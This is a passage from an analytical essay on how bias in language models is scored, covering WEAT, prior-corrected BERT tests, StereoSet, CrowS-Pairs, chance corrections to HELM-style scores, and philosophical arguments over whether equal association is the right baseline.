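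Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effect size hard to interpret for short lists. If each target list contains one word, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two values of s, so the effect size is 2 or −2 however small the difference is. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", both times with the maximum effect size. A test that compared only "honourable" with "lazy" would have the same defect.

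In newer models a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, so a researcher must also decide which embedding to use. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* applied three versions of the career and family test to BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words. The original version gave an effect size of 0.63, one that placed the words in bland sentences gave 0.05, and one that combined results from many sampled sentences gave 0.40.

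### Correcting for what a model expects anyway

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a test that uses BERT's probabilities directly. If BERT fills the blank in "BLANK is a programmer" with "he" more often than with "she", part of the reason may be that it prefers "he" at the start of any sentence. Their score removes this general preference, which they call the prior. For "honourable", the steps are:

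1. Give the model "BLANK is honourable" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
2. Give it "BLANK is BLANK", with the descriptor hidden too, and record the probability of "he" in the first blank. This is the prior.
3. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the one for "he".

Suppose the priors are 0.7 for "he" and 0.3 for "she". If the probabilities are unchanged when the sentence includes "honourable", both ratios are 1 and the score is zero. If "honourable" brings them to 0.5 each, the score is log(0.5/0.7) − log(0.5/0.3), or −0.85, a lean toward women. The proportions are those of the 7,000/3,000 example, and 0.85 is the logarithm of that ratio, 2.33. Comparing the uncorrected probabilities directly would give the opposite results, a lean toward men in the first case and no lean in the second, because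 that comparison tests for equal shares. The prior-corrected score is a difference between two PMIs, so a score of zero means independence within one sentence pattern.

If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, a score of zero would also mean swap invariance in that pattern, since "honourable" would be equally likely after "he is" and "she is". BERT's predictions for different blanks can be inconsistent, so a score of zero may not correspond exactly to swap invariance.

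Kurita and colleagues compared their prior-corrected score with WEAT on five sets of words, including sets for career and family, science and arts, and racial associations. With BERT's embeddings, WEAT showed no statistically significant association in any set at the 1 per cent level, while their score showed one in all five. For career and family, the effect size was 0.50 with WEAT and 1.13 with their score. They conclude that either WEAT is a poor test for BERT or researchers need a better way to extract its embeddings. A researcher who had used only WEAT might have reported that BERT was unbiased.

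Of 234 adjectives for positive traits, BERT associated 80 per cent more strongly with "he" than with "she". It did the same with 79 per cent of 292 adjectives for negative traits. BERT therefore associated men with faults nearly as often as with virtues, which a test of only positive words like "honourable" would have missed. Correcting for the prior evidently does not ensure that as many traits lean female as male.

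The score compares two groups at a time. For race, Gallegos and colleagues describe a later measure, the Categorical Bias Score, which takes the variance of the corrected values across all the groups. It is zero when every group has the same value.

### The 50 per cent ideal

Two widely used benchmarks from 2020 measure how often a model prefers one option in a pair to the other, and treat 50 per cent as ideal. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked crowd workers to write sentences about a group, each with three possible completions. One item is "Girls tend to be more BLANK than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which a model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype. According to Nadeem and colleagues, a model that scores 50 per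 cent either has no preference or prefers stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often.

A score that counts how often a model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype records only the direction of each preference, not its strength. A model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half the items and the anti-stereotype in the other half would score 50 per cent. A model that gave the stereotype 51 per cent and the anti-stereotype 49 per cent in every item would score 100 per cent. A model with no preference would tie on every item, and would score 0 if only strict preferences for the stereotype count.

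A StereoSet item also compares two descriptors for one group, whereas all four conditions compare groups. If a model gave "soft" a higher probability than "determined" for both girls and boys, the item about girls would count as a stereotype, even though the model treated the two genders the same. The probability of "soft" might be higher partly because it is a more common word.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, change the group instead. The two sentences in each of their 1,508 pairs are nearly identical. In one pair, for example, the first sentence is about a discovery you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist, and the second replaces "female" with "male". They hide the shared words one at a time, leave the group word visible, and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. They score the shared words because a name like "John" may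 be more probable than "Shaniqua" just from being more common in the training text. The ideal for any one pair is therefore close to swap invariance, and the ideal score over the whole set is 50 per cent. BERT scored 60.5, and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

Nangia and colleagues recognised that a score of 50 per cent was not enough to show that a model was unbiased. They also compared how strongly each model preferred one sentence to the other, and argued that an unbiased model's preferences would cluster tightly around zero. ALBERT, which had the highest bias score, also had the widest spread of preferences.

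The result of a bias test on paired sentences can depend on whether it scores the words the sentences share or the group words that differ. Scoring the group words is similar to testing for equal shares. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* scored BERT on the CrowS-Pairs sentences both ways. In the 60 pairs about disability, BERT preferred the stereotype 68 per cent of the time when the test scored the shared words and 47 per cent when it scored the group words, so it looked biased by the first method and roughly even-handed by the second. For gender, the figures were 58 and 67 per cent.

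Guessing at random also gives 50 per cent. Nadeem and colleagues therefore measure how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one, and combine this language modelling score, lms, with the stereotype score, ss:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

An ideal model scores 100, random guessing scores 50, and a model that always chooses the stereotype scores 0. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* reports an lms of 85.77 and an ss of 59.56 for BERT, which give it a score of 69.4.

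Researchers still use both parts of this approach. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which studies models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, converts the combined score into a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. A model that chose stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often, but picked the meaningless option a fifth of the time, would have a bias score of 0.2 because the score counts incompetence as bias. *AmchiBias* (2026), a set of sentence pairs about groups in the Indian state of Goa, reports the two measures separately. This seems preferable to combining them, because readers can see whether a bias score near 50 comes from a model that understands the sentences.

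### Zero or merely equal

Most of these scores are differences between groups, so they are zero whenever the groups are equal, even if the association with each group is strong. PMI for a single group can be used to distinguish equal association from no association. Of the 601,468 people and characters in the newspapers that Borenstein and colleagues studied, about 135,000 had no identifiable gender. If "honourable" had described 1 per cent of the men, 1 per cent of the women and none of the others, its PMI would have been about 0.25 with each gender. The difference between men and women would be zero, but "honourable" would not be strictly independent of gender, because it would describe only people whose gender was identifiable.

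Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, build this distinction into their definition of an unbiased system. They used an image generator to make 50 sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in the same scene. They showed the pictures to four models and asked, for example, whether a person in hospital scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. Naming the mostly male occupation scored 1, naming the mostly female occupation scored −1, and a refusal or any other answer scored 0. A group's association score is its average over many pictures.

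They accept two kinds of unbiased output. In the first, "Ambiguity-in, Ambiguity-out", the picture does not contain enough information, so the model declines to choose or chooses at random, and the score for every group is zero. In the second, "Ambiguity-in, Consistency-out", something other than race or gender makes one answer more likely, such as a business suit that might suggest high status. The model may then give that answer as long as it does so equally often for all four people, which makes the scores equal but not zero.

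None of the four models met either standard for occupations. All of them tended to assign the mostly male occupation to men and the mostly female one to women, and the differences were statistically significant. Refusals were too rare to bring the scores to zero, at 14 per cent or less for each gender in every model.

Whether equal rates should be high or low depends on the descriptor and the evidence. If a story describes someone returning a lost wallet, a model has good reason to call that person honourable, so equally high rates for women and men are desirable. If nothing in the story suggests that the person is lazy, equal rates of "lazy" are not enough, because a model that called 40 per cent of both women and men lazy would have the same difference of zero as a model that called nobody lazy. A researcher would therefore need to report the rate for each group as well as the gap.

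## Whether a score of zero shows that a model is unbiased

Even after researchers define zero association, they seldom measure exactly zero. A score well above zero doesn't always indicate bias, and a strongly biased model can score zero. Some of the reasons are statistical, and others involve how common a group's names are or how writers refer to its members.

### How chance raises the score

When "honourable" appears with only four group words, a model that is equally likely to produce male and female words averages about 0.19 on HELM's score. This is the average over the 16 equally likely sequences of male and female that four group words can form. The table gives the score for each split and what it adds to the average.

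| Split | Sequences | Score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 or 0–4 | 2 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 3–1 or 1–3 | 8 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2–2 | 6 of 16 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.1875. For any even number n of co-occurrences, the same reasoning gives

expected score = C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1) ≈ 0.4 / √n

where C(n, n/2) is the number of sequences that split evenly. The expected score is 0.12 for 10 co-occurrences, 0.04 for 100 and 0.013 for 1,000. Because of the square root, a researcher needs a hundred times as much text to make the error ten times smaller.

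Averaging over many adjectives doesn't remove the error caused by small samples, because an unsigned score is never negative and chance deviations can't cancel out. With 100 adjectives and four co-occurrences each, an even-handed model would average about 0.19 almost every time, instead of zero. This error can also make an even-handed model appear more biased than one that favors men. A model that leans 60–40 toward men in a large body of text scores about 0.10, while an even-handed model that writes short summaries, with ten co-occurrences per adjective, averages 0.12.

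The problem is worse for race, where the expected score is 0.30 with three equally likely groups and four co-occurrences. A higher score for race than for gender may therefore reflect only the number of groups.

These figures assume that the group words are independent of one another, which they usually aren't. A story about one honourable man may contain "he", "his" and "him", and all three will be male. If 100 group words refer to 25 people, four words each, the expected score is 0.08, the same as for 25 coin tosses, instead of 0.04.

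A skewed model can also score zero when the counts are small. If 70 per cent of a model's group words near "honourable" are male in the long run, a sample of four will still split evenly between male and female, and so score zero, about 26 per cent of the time. A model with no skew scores zero 37.5 per cent of the time, so a zero from four co-occurrences does little to show which kind of model produced it.

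### Subtracting what chance would produce

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out a correction for a related problem. They were studying gaps in a model's performance between groups, such as differences in accuracy, and not word associations, but the arithmetic is similar. They examined six ways of summarising such gaps, including the difference between the best and worst group and the variance across groups. All six overstated the true gaps on average. For the variance, the size of the error is known:

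expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Sampling variance is how much a group's measured accuracy would vary from one random sample of people to the next. In one simulation, a model had a true accuracy of 80 per cent for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The sampling variance is then 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032, so the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

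Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance corrects for this. The result can be negative, in which case Lum and colleagues set it to zero. When the true value is zero, the estimates will therefore still average slightly above zero, because none can be negative.

Calculating a margin of error requires a second correction. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the result for each sample and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. But this resampling adds random variation. In the simulation with equal accuracy, the ranges missed the true variance of zero in all 1,000 runs, whether the estimate was uncorrected or corrected once. With a "double-corrected" estimate, which also subtracts the variation from resampling, the ranges included zero in 99.7 per cent of runs.

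The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on records from a 1994 census database to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, and measured the share of actual high earners in each group that it identified. The uncorrected ranges indicated a definite disparity by race and another by age. The double-corrected ranges included zero for both. Some groups were tiny, with American Indians and Eskimos making up 0.9 per cent of the test data. Lum and colleagues do not conclude that the model was fair, and they warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee fairness.

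Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, subtract chance from a score that is closer to HELM's. They sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and changed details such as the nationalities involved. If b requests are refused only in one version and c only in the other, their signed bias is

(b − c) / (b + c)

and the unsigned bias is its absolute value. A three-to-one split of four changed verdicts gives 0.5. This is always twice HELM's distance for two groups, so the chance average for four changes is 0.375 and the excess is 0.125. By the same method, the three-to-one split in HELM's example about mathematicians shrinks from 0.25 to 0.0625.

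When Martorell and colleagues swapped countries on the American and Chinese sides, the models' unsigned bias on requests about power averaged 0.14 above chance, compared with −0.004 for a swap of two neutral countries. The neutral result was close to zero, as it should be if the correction for chance is sound, because the labels in that pairing were arbitrary.

To compare eight languages, researchers measured the gap between the language in which a model refused most often and the one in which it refused least. Chance variation makes this gap positive even without bias. To estimate how large it would be by chance, they randomly shuffled each request's eight verdicts among the languages and recalculated the gap, repeating this 2,000 times. Measured as an odds ratio, the real gap was between 1.48 and 1.99 times the shuffled one, depending on the type of request.

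Researchers could do the same with word associations, but shuffling would change the baseline. Suppose 70 per cent of the group words in a model's output are male. Shuffling the group words among the outputs preserves that percentage, so "honourable" would then appear with about 70 per cent male words and have a HELM score of around 0.2. If researchers subtracted that score, zero would mean that the word and gender were independent. To keep equal shares as the baseline, they would have to simulate coin tosses instead of shuffling.

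A range of scores around zero can also count as unbiased. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, tested seven models on words for character and personality, using the prior-corrected score of Kurita and colleagues. They call a model unbiased if the difference between genders is not statistically significant, or if gender explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores. The second condition ensures that a trivial difference doesn't count as bias just because the test is very large. The first can pass a model with a substantial difference between genders, because a small test will often fail to detect it.

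A score of zero also applies only to the groups tested. ALBERT was unbiased between women and men by this standard, but it was the most biased of the models for a non-binary category that Shrestha and colleagues label "neo". RoBERTa-large was the most biased between women and men but showed little or no bias for "neo".

### Rare names look unpleasant

More data would reduce the errors from chance, but not those from word frequency. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether WEAT, which is based on cosine similarity, picks up real prejudice. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, written between 2010 and 2014.

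1. Train one set of embeddings on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas.
2. For each area, continue the training on 500,000 local tweets, so that the embeddings pick up local usage.
3. Run WEAT on each area's embeddings to measure how much closer Black names are to unpleasant words, and white names to pleasant ones.
4. Repeat all this five times and average the results.
5. Compare each area's score with five other indicators of racial animus there.

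The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were related to each indicator, before and after adjusting for how often Black names appeared in the area's tweets relative to white names. A value of 0 means no relation, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Indicator | No controls | Controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.10 |
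| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 |

Without controls, all five relationships were significant, but three were in the opposite direction from what was expected. Areas where white people expressed more racial resentment had lower anti-Black WEAT scores. All five relationships remained significant after controlling for the usual variables, such as poverty, education and population density, but none did after controlling for name frequency.

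Van Loon and colleagues explain this by noting that embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and that people use negative words less often than positive ones. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words, even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it. Black names are rarest in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get high scores, which roughly measure how seldom people there mention Black names.

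The evidence is strongest for implicit bias, where controlling for name frequency reduced the relationship by about three quarters. For residential segregation, the relationship stayed at −0.12 and only its significance changed. The study also used only one type of embedding, Word2Vec, and compared regions with one another, so it doesn't show that frequency accounts for all of the anti-Black association that WEAT finds in ordinary web text. But a WEAT score can evidently be above zero because a group is small, and researchers who compare groups of different sizes need to rule this out.

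Frequency also affects cosines through the length of the group words' vectors, which is one reason Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

A test that compares cosines can also give a score of zero when a descriptor is more strongly linked to one group, as measured by inner products. Suppose the vector for "honourable" has length 1, and its inner products with the vectors for two group words are 2.5 and 2. If the group words' vectors have lengths 5 and 4, both cosines are 0.5 and the score is zero, even though the inner product is larger for the first group.

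Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association, which is the inner product of a descriptor's vector with the gender direction, without normalizing the descriptor vector's length. They used it to compare a set of embeddings with the text the embeddings were trained on. On average, most words were no more gendered in the embeddings than in the text, but stereotyped words such as "nurse" had a stronger gender association in the embeddings.

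A score of zero also applies only to the word pairs used to compute it. A descriptor that has no association with the difference between "man" and "woman" may still have one with the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman". This may explain why Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that words still cluster by gender after researchers remove the gender direction from the embeddings.

### When a group goes without saying

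Linguists call a category unmarked when people take it for granted and seldom name it, as they do with women in nursing. A text can be mostly about an unmarked group and still contain few words that name the group.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories, each about one surgeon, with 80 men and 20 women in total, but indicates gender for only ten of the men and ten of the women. The score is zero because the indicated genders are evenly split, but a reader who pictures a man unless told otherwise will imagine 90 men and 10 women. English pronouns limit this effect for gender, since it is hard to write much about a surgeon without "he" or "she". Pronouns don't indicate race, so a writer who takes whiteness for granted can easily describe a white surgeon at length without indicating the surgeon's race.

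Ohamadike and colleagues looked for a similar asymmetry in embeddings in *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), published in the *Social Science Computer Review*. Many studies of racial bias average the embeddings of each group's names and subtract one average from the other. They use the result as an axis with a group at each end, which assumes that the two ends are symmetrical and that neutral words fall in the middle. Ohamadike and colleagues built such axes from African and European names in three sets of embeddings, one trained on Wikipedia and news, one on South African news and one on Google News, and measured where neutral and emotionally charged words fell.

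Both kinds of word were closer to the white end, most of all in the embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news. Ohamadike and colleagues interpret this as whiteness serving as the default. If they are right, zero should not be at the midpoint of the axis, because a word at the midpoint would be closer to the African names than an ordinary neutral word is. But word frequency might produce the same pattern, since embeddings group common words together and European names are probably more common than African names in at least two of these sources.

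Compared with separate measurements for each group, the axis also exaggerated words' closeness to the Black end in the Wikipedia and Google embeddings, and to the white end in the South African ones. Ohamadike and colleagues suggest that the group whose names vary more has a stronger influence on the axis.

A default can also appear in sentences that don't otherwise suggest a gender. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly each word was associated with "she" rather than "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They picked 500 words with almost no association either way and had ChatGPT write sentences containing them. They discarded any sentence with a strongly gendered word and made two versions of each remaining sentence, one with "he" and one with "she". A model counts as neutral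 on a pair if it assigns neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

The 28 models tested were neutral on only 9 to 41 per cent of the sentences. For "We appreciate that BLANK's here", 22 of them preferred the male pronoun. Stricter limits on gendered words hardly changed the results, and the figures for the shortest sentences moved by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A model that simply reproduced its training text should do well on this test, and Belem and colleagues regard the low scores as bias from an unknown source. The test itself may partly explain them, because it selects words that are independent of gender but then scores models on whether they give the male and female versions of a sentence equal probability. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the training text and every other word were independent of gender, a model that matched the text perfectly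 would give the male version twice the probability of the female version and fail on every pair. A prior-corrected score would avoid this problem.

But a general preference for "he" cannot be the whole explanation, because several models preferred "she". For MosaicML's model MPT 30B, female-leaning pairs outnumbered male-leaning pairs by 58 percentage points in the shortest sentences. In a filtered version of WinoBias, an older set of sentences about occupations, male-leaning pairs were ahead by 72 points for the same model. Which gender the model appears to favour therefore depends on which set is used.

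### Opposite leanings that cancel

The same experiment shows how a signed average can hide large preferences. In sentences of up to 20 words, Meta's OPT 6.7B preferred "he" just 3 percentage points more often than "she", but it was neutral on only about a third of the pairs. It preferred "he" in roughly 35 per cent of them and "she" in 31 per cent. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, had an equally small difference and was neutral on about a quarter.

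Biases also cancel out when results are averaged across models. In PowerBench, the average refusal rates for the eight languages were within five percentage points of one another for every type of request. Individual models had larger gaps between languages, but their rankings of the languages by refusal rate were almost unrelated, so averaging reduced the gaps. Someone who uses only one model is exposed to that model's bias rather than the average.

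Because HELM's score is unsigned, opposite biases on different adjectives can't cancel out. Biases can still cancel out within a single adjective, including between groups that overlap. Suppose a model uses "honourable" for 40 white men, 10 white women, 10 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women have 50 uses each, and so do white and Black people, so the gender and racial scores are both zero. Treating the four combinations as separate groups gives a score of 0.30.

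Splitting the data more finely exposes such patterns but leaves fewer observations in each group. With 100 uses of a word, an unbiased model's score would average about 0.04 for two groups and 0.07 for four. Lum and colleagues found that some combinations of race and gender in their census data contained fewer than 50 people, and that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person. A test that divides people this finely needs much more text or a correction for chance, and probably both.

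It would help if researchers reported three figures for each model: the signed average, the unsigned average minus its chance value, and the share of items on which the model is close to neutral. OPT 6.7B would look balanced on the first and strongly gendered on the third.

### The zero of the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have had a similar argument about the Implicit Association Test, on which WEAT is based. In the race version, people sort faces and words with two keys. White faces share a key with pleasant words in one task and with unpleasant words in the other, and the score compares a person's average speed in the two tasks. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* reports that in 1998 the test's inventors interpreted a score of zero, which means equal speed in both tasks, as showing no preference between Black and white people. This interpretation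 allows researchers to call any positive score an automatic preference for white people.

In 2006, Blanton and Jaccard challenged the assumption that a score of zero on the Implicit Association Test means no preference. They argued that the scale is arbitrary, because the test may rank people by their preferences without establishing which score means no preference. Greenwald, one of the test's inventors, and his colleagues defended the test. In 2015, Blanton and others used a regression to argue that people with no preference score about half a standard deviation above zero.

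If scores followed a bell curve with an average one standard deviation above zero, a shift of that size would reduce the share of people scored as preferring white people from 84 per cent under the standard scoring to 69 per cent under the revised one.

The regression approach uses an outside measure, such as the difference in how people judge or treat Black and white individuals. The researcher fits a line that predicts this measure from the test scores and finds the score at which the predicted difference is zero. One weakness is that the method needs an outside measure whose zero is beyond dispute. Another is that if the test predicts that measure poorly, the line is nearly flat and the point where it crosses zero is very uncertain.

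Cvencek and colleagues used balanced identity theory to defend the original zero in 2021. According to this theory, people who associate themselves with a group, and the group with good things, will also associate themselves with good things. The strength of each link should depend on the product of the other two. A product depends on where zero lies, since adding one to both factors turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 3 × 4 = 12. If the test's zeros were in the wrong place, the data should not fit the predicted pattern. Cvencek and colleagues combined data from many experiments, found the pattern, and concluded that the zero is valid.

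*Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* rejects this kind of evidence for the self-esteem version of the test. It argues that the balance principle is not a strong test, and that the scores do not agree with ratings by people who know the participants or even with other implicit measures. This objection mainly concerns whether the test ranks individuals correctly, so it does not settle which score on the race version indicates no bias. Neither side seems to have persuaded the other.

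WEAT has the same weakness, because equal cosines, like equal response speeds, are a property of the measurement and don't show that a model is unbiased. Correlations with other measures of prejudice cannot establish which score means no bias, since adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Even if the link between WEAT scores and implicit bias across American cities had survived the control for name frequency, it would not have shown which score an unprejudiced city should get.

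## The moral and epistemic case for equal association

No measurement can show that an unbiased model would associate "honourable" equally with every group. The claim needs an argument, which the people who build bias tests have rarely offered. A defender of the baseline could argue from the word's meaning, from the lack of a better standard, or from the respect owed to the people a model describes. Each argument has at least one doubtful premise, and some support a different kind of equality from the one HELM measures.

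### The argument from irrelevance

1. Gender and race are no part of what "honourable" means.
2. An unbiased speaker does not let features that are no part of a word's meaning influence whom she applies it to.
3. Therefore an unbiased speaker would associate "honourable" equally with women and men, and with every racial group.

The defender adds that a model should meet the standard of an unbiased speaker. This reasoning applies Aristotle's rule to treat like cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), the rule is generally accepted, and the crucial question is which respects are relevant when judging whether cases are alike. On the defender's view, the meaning of the word answers that question. Because "honourable" is about conduct, only conduct is relevant to whether someone is honourable.

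Premise 1 fits the modern meaning of honour better than the historical one. For centuries a woman's honour meant chiefly her chastity, while a man's had more to do with courage and keeping his word. A defender can reply that the premise concerns the modern meaning, or can switch to a word with less of this history, such as "honest".

Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a feature outside a word's meaning can still be evidence about whom the word applies to. Gender isn't part of the definition of "tall", but men are taller on average, so anyone who uses one threshold for everybody will call more men than women tall. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, the philosopher Rima Basu discusses a similar example from Virginia Valian, in which someone assumes that a man at a table is more likely than a woman to be the chief executive, because most chief executives are men.

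A good reply is that such evidence matters only while the relevant facts are unknown. If a story describes someone returning a lost wallet, the person's gender adds little or no evidence about whether they are honourable. Premise 2 could therefore say that an unbiased speaker ignores gender once she knows what the person did. This version is much more plausible, but it supports swap invariance, where changing the person's gender in a sentence leaves the probability of "honourable" unchanged, rather than equal association across a whole body of text.

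Suppose a writer reports on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Of these, 100 men and 150 women do something honourable, and the writer uses the word "honourable" for exactly those 250 people. Gender did not influence the choice of word, but 60 per cent of its uses describe women, and a HELM-style score is 0.1. To reach the original conclusion, the defender has to assume that honourable conduct is equally common among the men and women in the text.

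Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, from proportional equality, which gives people amounts in proportion to what they are due. The two coincide only when people are equal in the relevant respect. The writer satisfies proportional equality, but a test with a uniform reference requires numerical equality.

Even if men and women behaved equally well, the argument would not justify HELM's formula. If gender is irrelevant to the word, the word should appear at the same rate per mention of men as per mention of women. Equal rates give equal shares only when a text mentions men and women equally often.

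### The argument from the lack of a rival standard

1. A bias score needs a reference distribution.
2. An unequal reference needs a reason, namely a relevant difference between the groups.
3. For a trait such as being honourable, nobody has established a relevant difference.
4. Therefore the reference should be equal.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. No census counts honourable people, and it is difficult to see how one could. People disagree about what honour requires. Records of medals and criminal convictions depend on who was eligible for a medal and whom the police chose to arrest. If census takers asked the neighbours, the answers would contain the stereotypes the test is meant to detect. An experimenter can record who returns a lost wallet, but that is only one kind of honourable conduct.

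Even with a perfect scale of honourableness, someone would have to decide how high a person must score to be called honourable. Suppose two groups of equal size had the same average score, but one group's scores were spread 10 per cent more widely. If the word applied to everyone above the average, each group would contain half of the honourable people. If it applied only to people at least two standard deviations above the average (measured in the less varied group), the more varied group would contain about 60 per cent of them.

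The premise doesn't hold for every descriptor. For "violent", crime records show a large difference between men and women, so a defender who relies on this argument has to check each descriptor separately.

Thierry Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, in effect rejects premise 1. He argues that bias implies deviation from a norm, and that norms vary with culture and political belief. Opinions, tastes and preferences have no universal norm, so removing bias from a model also expresses a point of view. He would rather developers document their filters and adapt them to each use than pursue a neutral model. If he is right, the distance from equality is still a fact about a model, but calling it bias requires a defence of equality as the norm. A defender of equal association can accept this and offer premise 2 as the defence.

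### The presumption of equality

Premise 2 has a counterpart in political philosophy called the presumption of equality. This principle holds that everyone should get an equal share of whatever a society distributes, unless relevant differences justify unequal shares. The burden of proof is on whoever favours unequal shares.

In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, Stefan Gosepath gives the standard example of a parent dividing a cake. If no child can give a convincing reason for a larger slice, the slices should be equal. Gosepath argues that people who regard one another as equals owe one another reasons for how they divide things, and here no one could justify giving a child less. He argues that the absence of reasons would not be enough by itself to require equality, since one could also respond by calling all divisions acceptable, drawing lots, or leaving everything where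 it is. A lottery wouldn't justify a smaller slice either, unless everyone had agreed to it.

Letting a language model copy the word use in its training text is like leaving everything where it is. By Gosepath's reasoning, the existing distribution needs as much justification as any other. This is probably the presumption's most useful point for defending the baseline, because it answers the common view that a model is neutral if it merely reflects what people have written.

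The rest of the analogy is weaker. The presumption covers goods that a society can distribute. Gosepath includes prestige among them, so praise might qualify. But calling someone honourable is also a claim that can be true or false, and a person who has acted honourably deserves the word more than someone who hasn't. Gosepath says that once the relevant criteria are known, they determine the distribution and equal shares no longer take priority. Conduct is one such criterion, so the presumption would apply only where the text gives no information about a person's character.

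The presumption also gives equal shares to people, whereas HELM's reference gives equal shares to groups. Suppose a population of 100 people has three racial groups of 60, 30 and 10. If each person gets equal praise, the groups get 60, 30 and 10 per cent of it, which HELM's formula scores at 0.27. To score zero, a model has to give each group a third of the praise, so each member of the smallest group gets six times as much as each member of the largest.

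In *The Presumption of Equality*, Cynthia Stark (2018) doubts that philosophers have justified the presumption even for money. She argues that equal worth does not entail equal shares, because other distributions also respect it, including a winner-takes-all lottery in which everyone has the same chance. She also rejects Gosepath's comparison with the presumption of innocence. A court can presume innocence without believing that the accused is innocent, because the presumption is only a rule for how to act until the court knows more. Stark understands the presumption of equality as a rule about what to believe, namely that an equal division is just unless something defeats it.

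Her comparison suggests that a researcher could better defend the baseline by treating equality as a rule for testing, without believing that all groups are equally honourable. But such a rule needs a justification too. Stark notes that one defence of the presumption of innocence appeals to the serious harm of convicting an innocent person. The corresponding defence here would be that overlooking a prejudiced model does more harm than suspecting an accurate one. That may well be true, but it is a claim about consequences that needs evidence.

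On this reading, an unequal association would be a reason to investigate a model but would not by itself prove bias. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) says that egalitarians treat departures from equality as "prima facie suspect", meaning suspect until someone explains them.

### Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

An obvious objection is that not knowing the true shares doesn't show that they are equal. The principle of indifference in probability theory, which John Maynard Keynes named but criticized, seems to answer this objection. It gives each alternative the same probability if there is no known reason to expect one more than another. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing else is known, each door has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. Likewise, someone with no reason to think that an honourable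 person is more likely to be a man than a woman would give each a probability of one half.

The principle of indifference can give conflicting probabilities when the same alternatives can be described in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading the probability evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. Spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4, and over volumes 1/8.

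Word associations have the same problem. A researcher might see no reason to expect either gender to be honourable more often, which gives equal rates. Or she might see no reason to expect a given use of "honourable" to describe a man rather than a woman, which gives equal shares. If a text mentions men more often than women, the rates and the shares can't both be equal. Equal rates seem the better choice, because the researcher knows that the text mentions men more often, which is a reason to expect more of the uses to describe men.

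The answer also depends on how finely the groups are divided. HELM's list of Asian surnames includes both "Chen" and "Singh". Splitting it into East Asian and South Asian lists would turn three groups into four and raise the total Asian share in the uniform reference from a third to a half. If a model had scored zero with three groups and its Asian share split evenly between the two new ones, the same outputs would now score 0.17. Someone who knows nothing about the groups has no reason to prefer one division over the other.

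Critics object that the principle derives information from ignorance. Its defenders reply that it is a way of handling ignorance, since assigning unequal probabilities would imply some knowledge. The critics respond that someone who knows nothing should use a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or assign none at all.

Using a range of reference values instead of a single one would change what a bias test can conclude. In HELM's example about mathematicians, the male share is 3/4. If the reference share for men could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the score is between 0.15 and 0.35, so the output differs from every acceptable reference. If the reference could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the score is between 0 and 0.75, and no output can be counted as biased.

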